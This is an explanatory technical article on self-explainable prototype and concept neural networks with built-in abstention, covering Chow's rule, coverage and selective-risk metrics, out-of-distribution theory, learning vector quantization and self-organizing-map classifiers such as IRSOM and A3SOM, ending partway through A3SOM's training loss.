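# Self-explainable neural networks that abstain by construction: architectures and their evaluation

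## What it means for a network to explain itself and to abstain

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of laboratory measurements, and returns one class from a fixed list. Nobody can read the reasons for an ordinary classifier's answer from its millions of learned numbers, and it returns a class for every input, even one that belongs to no class on the list. Self-explainable neural networks compute the answer from parts that a person can inspect. Some also abstain, returning no class when those parts support none or support several about equally. The case can then go to a person or to a further test. Abstention is also called rejection or the reject option.

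A much simpler way to make a classifier abstain is to train an ordinary network and discard every answer whose highest class probability falls below a cut-off. This is called a post-hoc confidence threshold, and the probability it uses is the maximum softmax probability. It takes no extra computation, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, counted it among the best confidence scores for a trained network. An architecture with built-in abstention is therefore worth the extra work only if it abstains on the right cases more often or lets a person see why it abstained.

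### Explanation as part of the computation

Engineers commonly explain a neural network by running a second program, called an explainer, on the trained model. The explainer estimates, for instance, which pixels contributed most to the answer, but it only approximates the network. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that such post-hoc methods often fail to capture how the network turned the input into a prediction. A self-explainable network produces its explanation in the same pass as its prediction, without a separate explainer. Ji and colleagues call such networks "self-interpretable" and list "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms.

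Their survey divides these networks into five families. Two of them, prototype-based and concept-based networks, share a simple layout, which *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) puts into common notation. Ordinary layers turn the input into a list of numbers, z, that a person can't interpret. A further step turns z into a second list, p, in which every entry has a meaning. A final layer computes the class from p.

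In a prototype network, each entry of p measures how strongly the input resembles one stored or learned example, or part of one. Suppose a network for pet breeds has one prototype for a dark pointed ear and another for blue eyes, which count towards the class "Siamese cat" with weights of 2 and 3. A photograph that scores 0.9 on the ear and 0.8 on the eyes gives that class 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 points, and a reader can check both terms against the picture. In a concept network, each entry of p stands for a property with a human name. A bird classifier might output 0.95 for "has a red wing" and 0.03 for "has a hooked beak" before it names a species. If the wing is visibly brown, a reader knows which step went wrong. Concept networks usually need people to label the properties in the training images, while prototypes can be learned from class labels alone.

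This layout guarantees that the entries of p were used in the decision, but not that they mean what they appear to mean. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a drawing belongs to the class "happy" if it contains a sun or a dog. A prototype network can classify these drawings perfectly with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, which no viewer would recognise as one thing.

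### Novelty and ambiguity

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes an abstaining model as a predictor paired with a rejector. The predictor maps inputs to classes, and the rejector decides whether to let the prediction through. The model then returns either the predicted class or a special symbol that means no answer. The paper distinguishes two reasons for abstaining.

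Ambiguity rejection applies when an input fits two or more known classes about equally well. For example, two species of gull may differ only in leg colour, which is hidden when the bird in the photograph is standing in water. Collecting more photographs of gulls in water will not help, because the information needed to tell the species apart is missing from the image. Hendrickx and colleagues add that ambiguity can also arise when the functions the model can represent are too simple to match the true boundary between the classes, in which case more data will not remove the errors either.

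Novelty rejection, which some papers call the distance rule, applies when an input resembles nothing in the training data, such as a photograph of a lorry given to the gull classifier. Such inputs occur because no training set covers everything, a sensor breaks, conditions change after the data are collected, or someone designs the input to mislead the network.

An ordinary classifier cannot easily tell the two situations apart because of its last step, the softmax. This step raises e to the power of each raw class score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Only the differences between the raw scores affect the results. Raw scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 mean almost no evidence for any class, and scores of 5.02, 5.01 and 5.03 mean strong evidence for all of them, yet the softmax turns both sets into probabilities of about one third each. A lorry could also produce raw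 scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, which the softmax would turn into a probability of 98% for the second species of gull. In *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map*, Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues (2023) give the forced sum as their reason for replacing the softmax, when their network has to abstain, with a separate output between 0 and 1 for each class. These outputs can all be low together, or several can be high.

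### Chow's rule

The right cut-off depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. The standard rule for setting it goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) presents a version in which a correct answer carries no penalty, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, while refusing always has a penalty of c. Chow's rule is therefore to refuse when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c.

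With c = 0.2, five refusals carry the same penalty as one error, and the model answers only when p, the probability of its top class, exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on whether p exceeds this threshold, so p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so the model should always answer if c is 0.5 or more.

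A post-hoc confidence threshold applies Chow's rule to the network's estimated class probabilities, but the rule is optimal only with the true probabilities. The rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so it accounts for ambiguity between those classes but not for inputs that belong to none of them.

### Where the reject option sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort reject options by where the rejector sits relative to the classifier. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, passing or stopping each one by comparing it with the training data, without using the classifier's output. A hospital could put such a filter in front of a purchased classifier that it cannot modify. Since the filter has no access to the classifier's mistakes, it is mostly useful for catching inputs unlike the training data.

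A dependent rejector works from the classifier's output, typically by applying a threshold to the maximum softmax probability. It can catch ambiguous inputs and needs no retraining, but it can be no better than the score it receives. An integrated rejector forms a single model with the classifier, with "no answer" as one more possible output, so training shapes prediction and refusal together. A dependent rejector doesn't allow this, because the classifier has already used its capacity to fit every training example, including those the rejector will later reject. Integration requires a training method designed for the particular model, and usually more computation.

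Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 76 papers on reject options in neural networks and found that most use the dependent kind, which processes the output of an already trained network. The others train refusal into the network, either by adding an extra "reject" class or by using a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that covers both prediction and refusal.

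Hendrickx and colleagues also describe models in which refusal is a by-product of how the classes are modelled. If each class has its own model that marks out its region, an input outside every region is novel and an input inside two regions is ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "by construction"

Abstention by construction should mean abstention that follows from a network's architecture or training. In the literature on self-explainable networks, the idea covers three arrangements, which differ in how much of the abstention is built in.

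One is a score that can be near zero for every class. PIP-Net, the image classifier of Nauta and colleagues, adds up evidence as in the Siamese cat example: each prototype has a presence score between 0 and 1, no weight is negative, and the network applies no softmax after training. An image that contains none of the prototypes therefore scores close to zero for every class, which Nauta and colleagues describe as "I haven't seen this before". The network doesn't need training examples of images to refuse. Refusing an image still requires a cut-off for low scores, and its designers chose one for each class to measure how well PIP-Net rejects unfamiliar images.

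A network can also learn an output for abstention during training. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, has one branch that predicts the class and another that produces a number between 0 and 1, and it answers only if that number exceeds 0.5. Its loss function counts errors on the answered cases and adds a penalty when the share of answered cases drops below a target. Abstention is thus fully integrated into the network, but it is opaque, because the deciding number is computed from a hidden layer of 512 units that have no names or pictures attached. SelectiveNet trains only on examples of the known classes, so the only thing it can learn directly is again ambiguity, meaning which of those examples are hard to classify.

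The loosest usage covers a threshold added after training to quantities that the model already computes and a person can interpret. Hendrickx and colleagues cite several prototype methods that reject an input as novel when its nearest prototype is far away, and as ambiguous when its two nearest prototypes are at similar distances. A3SOM, the network of Creux and colleagues, fits this usage less directly. It arranges its prototypes on a two-dimensional grid, passes the distances between input and prototypes through further layers, and applies its thresholds to the resulting class outputs. It refuses when the largest output is too low or when the two largest are too close together. This is a dependent rejector in the terms of Hendrickx and colleagues, added at the same stage as a threshold on an ordinary classifier.

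The fair comparison therefore depends on the design. If A3SOM outperforms a confidence threshold, the improvement comes from the quantities it thresholds, because the procedure is otherwise the same. An improvement from SelectiveNet would come from its training. PIP-Net falls between the two, because its architecture makes low scores possible but the cut-off is chosen afterwards.

### Measuring refusals

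Suppose a researcher trains a network on some classes and tests it on 1,000 new inputs from those classes and 200 inputs from classes that were not in the training data. Whether the network answers an input depends on a single threshold applied to a single score.

| Test inputs | Total | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 1,000 | 950, of which 38 wrong | 50 |
| Unseen classes | 200 | 30 | 170 |

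Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. On the known classes, it is 950/1,000, or 95%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs, here 38/950, or 4%. Both figures need to be reported, because a model can bring its selective risk close to zero by answering only the easiest cases. Comparing two models requires either the same coverage for both or the whole risk–coverage curve for each, which plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold.

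Neither figure includes the 200 foreign inputs. The usual measure for these is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means accepted as known. It is the share of foreign inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. The threshold in the example does accept 95%, so FPR95 is 30/200, or 15%. FPR95 doesn't measure whether the accepted known inputs are classified correctly. Selective risk on known classes does, but it leaves out the accepted foreign inputs. All 30 of these get a wrong answer by definition, and if they count as errors, the rate rises from 4% to 68/980, about 7%.

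AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The table limits AUROC to between about 0.81 and 0.99. Of the 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 pairs of one known and one foreign input, there are 950 × 170 = 161,500 in which the known input passed and the foreign one did not, so the known input must have the higher score. In 50 × 30 = 1,500 pairs, only the foreign input passed, so it must have the higher score. The other pairs could go either way. Two networks with the same FPR95 can therefore differ considerably in AUROC.

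### What counts as foreign

All of these numbers depend on which foreign inputs the researcher picks. An unseen class, as in the example, is absent from the training data, while a hidden-label class is included without its labels. Creux and colleagues tested a hidden-label class on artificial data with six classes. They removed the labels from all of one class, and from 90% of the examples in the other five so that the hidden class would not be the only one with labels missing. The unlabelled points still influenced training, because part of A3SOM's loss function measures how far every example, labelled or not, lies from the prototypes. Prototypes could therefore move close to the hidden class during training. This imitates a real situation, such as a hospital whose records already contain tumours of a subtype that no one has yet described. But success on this test is not evidence that the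 network would refuse a class absent from its training data.

Hasan and colleagues describe a training method that uses "known unknown" samples, inputs from outside the target classes that the network learns to reject. If foreign test inputs came from the same source as these samples, they would test ordinary recognition.

How often a network wrongly accepts unfamiliar images also depends on how closely they resemble its training images. Nauta and colleagues trained a PIP-Net on photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog and set its thresholds to accept 95% of pet photographs. With those thresholds, it accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. Birds have eyes and live outdoors among leaves, as many photographed dogs do. A dog breed left out of training would presumably have been harder to refuse than birds or cars.

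## What mathematical analysis establishes about built-in abstention

### Softmax, sigmoid and distance outputs

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw class scores, or logits, and not on their overall level, so they cannot represent "none of these". Suppose a network with three classes gives one photograph the logits −5, −5 and 0, and another −8, −8 and −3. The softmax probability of the third class is 0.987 in both cases, so no cut-off on that probability can make the network classify the first photograph and abstain on the second.

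A3SOM applies a sigmoid to each class's logit s, giving an output of 1/(1 + e^−s) regardless of the other classes. The top output is then 0.5 for the first photograph and 0.047 for the second, so any cut-off between those values separates them.

Sigmoids also change what the network learns. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that softmax training raises the correct class's logit relative to the others, sometimes without lowering the others much. Each sigmoid output is trained separately, on examples that match its class and others that don't. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) argues that such outputs can naturally encode "none of the above". But the non-matching examples all come from other known classes. If a "herring gull" output is trained to be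 low only for other gulls, its value for a lorry depends on how the network extrapolates.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network makes the softmax probability of one class approach 1. A cut-off on the softmax probability therefore cannot catch these inputs. ReLUs are units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of them divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gaps between the logits keep growing, as long as no two classes have logits with identical slopes there. Sigmoid outputs help only in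 directions where every logit falls, which makes all the outputs approach 0. If one logit rises, its output approaches 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

The same paper proves the reverse for radial-basis networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples. The similarity is e^(−γ × squared distance), where γ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Far from every stored example, all the similarities are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. The theorem also gives a sufficient distance for this. With three classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, each probability is within 0.01 of one third at any distance above about 2.4 from the nearest stored example.

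Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial answer by adding an extra class to a ReLU network and proving that this class dominates the original ones as an input moves far from the training data. Both results concern inputs far from the training data, but a gull species left out of training is likely to lie close to the species used in training.

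### Chow's rule with known probabilities

For ambiguity between known classes, a simple threshold is the best rule for deciding when to abstain if the true class probabilities are known. This threshold rule, called Chow's rule, predicts or abstains on each input, whichever has the smaller expected penalty, so no other rule can have a lower average penalty.

Many users can't assign a numerical penalty to a refusal. They may instead want the highest coverage at a given selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for both goals. The model predicts the most likely class and refuses when the probability that this prediction is wrong exceeds a cut-off. An exchange argument shows why. Suppose a model refuses an input with a 10% chance of error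 and answers an equally common one with a 30% chance. Reversing the two decisions keeps coverage the same and reduces errors. Such an improvement is possible unless the model uses a single cut-off on the probability of error. For inputs exactly at the cut-off, the model may need to choose at random whether to answer. If 80% of inputs lie below the cut-off and 10% lie on it, the model reaches 85% coverage by answering a random half of those on it.

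The proof applies to every possible rejector, whether it is inside the network or separate from it. Built-in ambiguity rejection can therefore at best match a threshold on the true probabilities. The proof also extends to imperfect classifiers, for which the best rejector thresholds the probability that the classifier is wrong on each input. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order works equally well.

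In practice the probabilities are estimates, so a built-in method can outperform the softmax by ranking inputs better. Its task may also be easier because Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* develops a method that avoids estimating them. But better ranking doesn't require a new architecture. Franc and colleagues trained a separate uncertainty score for already trained classifiers, and it consistently outperformed common baselines.

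A post-hoc rejector can have an error guarantee even when the true probabilities are unknown. Conformal prediction measures how strange a new case would look with each possible label, compared with earlier cases, and keeps the labels that are not too strange. The set of kept labels misses the true label with a probability ε that the user chooses. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two classes and accepts a prediction only when the set contains exactly one label. An empty set is treated as novelty rejection, and a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection. An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so the error rate among answered cases is ε minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of single-label sets. With ε = 5%, 1% empty sets and 84% single-label sets, the error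 rate is 4/84, or 4.8%.

This result is exact when the predictor processes cases one at a time and learns from each, but needs an adjustment when the predictor is calibrated only once. It also requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A class that first appears after training violates that condition.

### Why the rule fails on unseen classes

Suppose a classifier is trained on two bird species, A and B, and is then used on photographs that may include a third, C. It can learn from its training data only how likely A and B are if the bird is one of them. For the first photograph in the table below, excluding C and rescaling the true probabilities gives A a probability of 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. For the second, the same calculation gives A a probability of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90.

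| Photograph | True probability of A | Of B | Of C (unseen) | Top probability among known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier rejects the bird that is probably known and accepts the one that is probably foreign, even though its estimates are perfect. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for some class probabilities, any given cut-off leads to a decision that differs from the best rule's. For example, if A and B are equally likely, the top probability is 0.5 whatever the chance of C.

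They also derived the best rule when both errors and foreign inputs matter. It refuses an input x when

a × (1 − p) + b × (f/k) > c.

Here p is the probability of the most likely known class, f is the density of foreign inputs at x, and k is the density of known inputs there. The weights a, b and c depend on the penalties, the share of foreign inputs and the number of refusals allowed. Without the middle term, this is Chow's rule. The middle term can make refusing the best decision even when p is close to 1.

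Examples of the known classes contain no information about f. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn the best rule from these examples alone. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture of known and foreign inputs. A hidden-label class provides such a mixture, so it is an easier problem than an unseen class. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved several further impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but found that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive if learnability is non-uniform rather than uniform, meaning that one sample size need not suffice for every case.

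Built-in abstention is subject to the same limits. A prototype network that refuses distant inputs relies on unknown classes lying far from its prototypes. That may often be true, but training on the known classes cannot establish it.

### Refusal when training data are scarce

A known class with few examples poses a different problem, because its label is on the list but the estimated probabilities are unreliable. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) derived a rule for this case based on epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. They measure it by regret, the expected extra loss of the trained model compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The model refuses when the regret for an input exceeds a fixed penalty for refusing, and they proved that this rule minimises the combined total of regret and refusal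 penalties.

The calculation considers many candidate models, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. When every error counts as 1, the regret is the average of the candidates' top probabilities minus the top probability of their averaged prediction. Suppose there are two equally plausible candidates and two photographs of gulls:

- The first gull is standing in water, which hides its legs. Both candidates give each of two species a probability of 0.5, so the regret is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
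- The second has juvenile plumage, which is rare in the training data. One candidate gives the first species 0.95 and the other gives the second species 0.95. Their average is again 0.5 for each, but the regret is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

Chow's rule treats the two photographs alike because their averaged probabilities are the same. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, the epistemic rule abstains only on the juvenile, for which more training photographs would help. It still classifies the gull in water, even though its answer is as likely to be wrong as right, because the ideal predictor would do no better. A user who wants to avoid errors therefore still needs ambiguity rejection.

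Franc and Paplham tested the rule by fitting cubic curves to simulated data, averaging over 3,000 trials. The rule had the lowest regret, averaged over all levels of coverage, at every size of training set. With few training examples, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of that uncertainty came from lack of data. The calculations were exact in this simulation, but neural networks need approximations, such as training several networks and comparing their predictions. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same definition based on expected regret. Neither the definition nor the rule requires prototypes or concepts, so they give self-explainable networks no particular advantage. The theory also does not cover unseen classes, because all the candidate models share one fixed list of classes.

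### Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), one of the simplest prototype classifiers, learns one or more prototypes for each class and assigns an input the class of its nearest prototype. A common reject option uses relative similarity, (d− − d+)/(d− + d+), where d+ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d− is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The score is 1 when the input coincides with a prototype and 0 when the two distances are equal.

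Suppose the two prototypes are at 0 and 1 on a line, distances are squared, and the model accepts inputs that score at least 0.5. For an input x on the side of the first prototype, d+ = x² and d− = (1 − x)². The condition becomes

(1 − 2x)/(2x² − 2x + 1) ≥ 0.5,

which simplifies to 2x² + 2x − 1 ≤ 0. The solutions run from (−1 − √3)/2 to (−1 + √3)/2, or from −1.366 to 0.366. By symmetry, the second prototype accepts inputs from 0.634 to 2.366. The model refuses everything in the gap between the two intervals as ambiguous and everything beyond their outer ends as too distant.

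One threshold can reject both points near the midpoint between the prototypes and points far from both, because a score of at least 0.5 requires d− to be at least three times d+. The two distances are similar near the midpoint, and also far away, where the gap between the prototypes is small relative to either distance. *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that, with two prototypes in any number of dimensions, each prototype's accepted region is a ball.

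Distances alone do not produce this behaviour. The table compares three scores computed from the same two prototypes. The softmax column uses negative squared distances as logits, and the last column gives the radial-basis similarity to the nearest prototype, with γ = 1.

| Input x | Relative similarity | Top softmax probability | Radial-basis similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.10 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
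| −3 | 0.28 | 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0 (first prototype) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The softmax probability is only 0.73 at the prototype itself. It rises as the input moves away from both prototypes, because the difference between the squared distances, 1 − 2x, keeps growing. The radial-basis similarity falls with distance, as it should, but at the midpoint it is 0.78 for both prototypes, so detecting ambiguity requires a second comparison.

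Relative similarity also has a weakness, because the size of the accepted region depends on the distance between the prototypes and not on the spread of the training data. Even if all examples of the first class lie within 0.2 of their prototype, the model still accepts an input at −1. Moving the second prototype from 1 to 10 would widen the accepted interval to between −13.66 and 3.66.

The score also doesn't show why the model refused an input. Brinkrolf and colleagues therefore label a refused input "borderline" if it lies in a double cone between the two prototypes, and an "outlier" otherwise. They tested this on steroid measurements from 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours. When they blended the measurements of accepted patients from the two classes, up to 82% of the resulting cases were labelled borderline and almost none were labelled outliers. When they added strong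 noise to five of the 32 measurements, 61% of cases were labelled outliers and 7% borderline. The labels thus matched the way the researchers had altered the data, although none of the altered cases was a real patient with a third condition.

### Distances in a learned feature space

The ball guarantees rejection only of inputs that are distant in the space where the model measures distance. Modern prototype networks compare the prototypes with the output of a feature extractor, which consists of the network's earlier layers, so an input far from all the training data can be mapped close to a prototype.

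A single ReLU is enough to show this. Suppose the two prototypes remain at 0 and 1, but the model first replaces x with max(0, x). Every negative input becomes 0, where the first prototype lies, and gets a relative similarity of 1. The accepted interval, which previously ended at −1.366, now contains every number below 0.366, including −1,000,000, although the accepted region in the feature space is no larger than before.

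The extractor discards information by design, because a good gull classifier should ignore the background and the lighting, but it may also discard what distinguishes a gull from an unseen class. Even the adrenal tumour model, which learned only a linear transformation of the measurements, showed a mild form of this. It was more sensitive to noise in measurements it had learned to treat as important. Without the transformation, noise in any measurement tended to produce outliers.

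### Radial-basis prototype classifiers

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, reviewed deep prototype networks and found that most end in a form of radial-basis network. Citing the theorem of Hein and colleagues, they attribute these networks' success at detecting foreign inputs to that structure. However, when a feature extractor precedes the radial-basis network, the theorem covers only inputs whose features are far from the prototypes.

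Their own classifier compares an input with a set of learned components. It detects a component with probability e^(−distance/σ), where σ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Each class has weights for components that should be present and for components that should be absent, and these weights add up to 1. The class score is the total weight of the expectations that the input meets.

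The theorems give a lower bound on how far a correctly classified input must move before its predicted class can change. Moving an input by a distance s changes its distance to each component by at most s, so each detection probability changes by a factor of at most e^(s/σ). If classes use only components that should be present, the predicted class stays the same for any s below (σ/2) × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the safe distance is about 1.04. Further theorems cover squared distances and a distance that ignores chosen directions of variation. If the model has a feature extractor, all of these theorems hold in the feature space instead of the input space.

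Saralajew and colleagues tested versions without an extractor on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed changes to each image of up to size 1. The version trained for robustness classified 87.8% of the test digits correctly. It still classified 62.8% correctly under attack by a standard set of programs, but the theorem could certify only 15.2%. A form of LVQ was less accurate (80.5%) but had a higher certified share (32.3%). The gap between the attacked and certified figures suggests the bounds are very cautious.

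These guarantees protect the classification of known inputs but do not ensure that the model rejects foreign ones. The scoring formula can even give foreign inputs a high score. Suppose a class puts a weight of 0.2 on one component being present and 0.8 on another being absent. An input that resembles neither component scores 0.8 for that class, however foreign it is. Using only components that should be present would remove the problem, since an input that resembles no component would then score close to zero for every class. But this restriction reduced the deep version's accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs from 87.8% to 28.6%.

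### Balanced prototype layouts

*Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) studies open-set recognition, the task of classifying inputs from known classes while refusing inputs from unseen ones. It bounds the share of unseen-class inputs that a prototype classifier accepts. The prototypes have fixed positions in the feature space, all at the same distance from the origin and averaging to zero. The classifier divides the input's distance to the nearest prototype by its average distance to the others, and accepts the input if this ratio is at most a threshold θ.

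Proofs show that, for any set of distinct prototypes, the accepted region is bounded and a small movement in the feature space changes the ratio only slightly. For balanced layouts, a version of the ratio that uses squared distances accepts exactly the points in a union of balls, one for each class. With two classes and a threshold of 1/3, these balls are the same regions as in the LVQ example.

The bound on false acceptance needs a much stronger assumption. After the model rescales all feature vectors to the same length, the vectors of foreign inputs must point in all directions about equally often. With C classes and d feature dimensions, the share of foreign inputs accepted is then at most

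C × e^(−(d − 1)t²/2) + C × δ.

The quantity t increases as the threshold becomes stricter, and δ measures how unevenly the foreign directions are spread. With eight classes, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0, 27 dimensions are enough to keep false acceptance below 1%. This works because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so a random foreign vector rarely points towards any prototype. But if δ is 0.05, the second term alone is 8 × 0.05 = 40%, and adding dimensions doesn't reduce it.

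Learned features may well break the assumption that directions are evenly spread. Sharma and Mourya note that training arranges features around the prototypes, so the features of foreign inputs can line up with the prototypes too. Even in a simulation with perfectly even directions, four classes, five dimensions and θ = 0.2, the bound was 66% when the actual rate was 0.9%. They recommend using the bound to compare dimensions rather than to predict error rates.

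The experiments with real images used eight dimensions, and the ratio often performed poorly. In one test, the network learned four classes of small colour photographs and had to refuse ten others. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.64, against 0.83 for a score based on the nearest training examples in the same feature space. With 80 known and 20 unseen classes, the ratio scored 0.52, barely above chance, and the nearest-neighbour score was 0.70. The features therefore contained information about novelty that the ratio did not capture.

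The ratio did better on images of colon tissue, with six known and three unseen types. It scored 0.82, matching the best alternative on the same features. The highest score on that dataset, 0.85, came from applying the ratio to an ordinary classifier after training, using the average features of each class instead of prototypes.

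## Experiments with hidden classes on self-organizing maps and hierarchical prototypes

How often a trained network refuses a class it was not trained to recognize depends on where that class falls in the network's feature space, which only experiments can measure. When Creux and colleagues kept a class's examples in the training data but removed their labels, A3SOM refused that class as a group. In other experiments, networks trained without whole classes of photographs or synthetic speech accepted many inputs from those classes.

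### Self-organizing maps

A self-organizing map is a grid of prototypes in which neighbours resemble each other. Each position on the grid, called a unit, holds one prototype with as many numbers as the input. If each input is a patient's 50 gene measurements, every unit holds 50 numbers that describe a typical patient.

During training, the algorithm takes an example, finds the unit with the closest prototype and moves that prototype towards the example. It also moves the prototypes of nearby units, but by a smaller fraction the farther they are from the winning unit on the grid:

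new prototype = old prototype + α × h × (example − old prototype).

The learning rate α sets the size of the steps, and h = e^(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance on the grid from the winning unit and σ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Suppose each input is a single number, α = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the example is 1.0, a winning prototype of 0.8 moves to 0.9. For a unit one step away on the grid, h is 0.61, so a prototype of 0.4 moves to about 0.58. Neighbouring prototypes end up similar because they move towards the same examples.

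Training a self-organizing map doesn't require labels. After training, researchers can colour each unit by the class of the examples closest to it and see which classes border each other. The explanation for an answer is the winning unit's prototype and the units around it.

### IRSOM and CRSOM

The laboratory in Évry, France, that developed A3SOM had already combined self-organizing maps with a reject option to classify RNA molecules. *IRSOM, a reliable identifier of ncRNAs based on supervised self-organizing maps* (Platon, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that separates coding RNA, which carries instructions for a protein, from non-coding RNA. The network calculates the similarity between the input and each unit of a 10 × 10 map as e^(−distance²/2), then passes these similarities to two sigmoid outputs, one for each class. IRSOM abstains when the two outputs differ by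 less than a cut-off.

Platon and colleagues tested IRSOM on eight species, with cut-offs from 0.1 for yeast to 0.8 for humans. It refused about 15% of the molecules on average and had a mean accuracy of 98%, against 97% for CPAT, the best of four existing tools. But they calculated IRSOM's accuracy only on the molecules it classified. At these rates, out of 100 molecules, IRSOM would classify 85 and get 1.7 wrong, while CPAT would classify all 100 and get 3 wrong. CPAT might have done as well if it had also refused its 15 least certain cases.

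IRSOM has only the ambiguity rule, but this rule also refuses some unfamiliar inputs. The difference between two outputs can't exceed the larger one, so with a cut-off of 0.8 on this difference, IRSOM refuses every molecule whose top output is below 0.8. On the human map, nearly all the refused units lay along the border between coding and non-coding RNA. One unit lay in a corner away from the border, and IRSOM refused its molecules because the non-coding output was too low. These molecules resembled neither class strongly, which is closer to novelty than to ambiguity, but IRSOM's refusals don't distinguish between the two.

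A new class can also look like a mixture of two known ones, so a refusal for ambiguity can be the first sign of a new class. For example, some non-coding RNAs turn out to produce small proteins, and biologists call these RNAs bifunctional. *IRSOM2* finds them with the same two-class model by treating the refused region as a third class.

The same laboratory's EvryRNA software platform includes a related classifier, *CRSOM*, which places several ordinary network layers after the map. It combines different sources of data about each RNA and learns how much weight to give each source in each cluster. Its reject options are meant to flag potential new classes as well as unreliable predictions, as are those of the later A3SOM.

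### How A3SOM works

A3SOM processes an input in four steps:

1. The map measures the distance from the input to every prototype. A map with 100 units produces 100 distances.
2. Fully connected layers of ReLUs turn these distances into one logit for each class.
3. A sigmoid turns each logit into an output between 0 and 1, so all the outputs can be low together.
4. Two rules decide whether to return the class with the highest output.

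The novelty rule requires a minimum highest output, and the ambiguity rule requires a minimum gap between the two highest outputs. Each class has its own threshold for each rule, so a network with six classes has twelve thresholds, and the network applies the two that belong to the predicted class. Suppose these are 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for ambiguity. Outputs of 0.90 and 0.85 break only the ambiguity rule, and outputs of 0.60 and 0.05 break only the novelty rule. Outputs of 0.40 and 0.35 break both, so a refusal can have more than one stated reason.

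Training adjusts the map and the other layers together. The loss function is

cross-entropy + γ × distortion + η × size of the weights.

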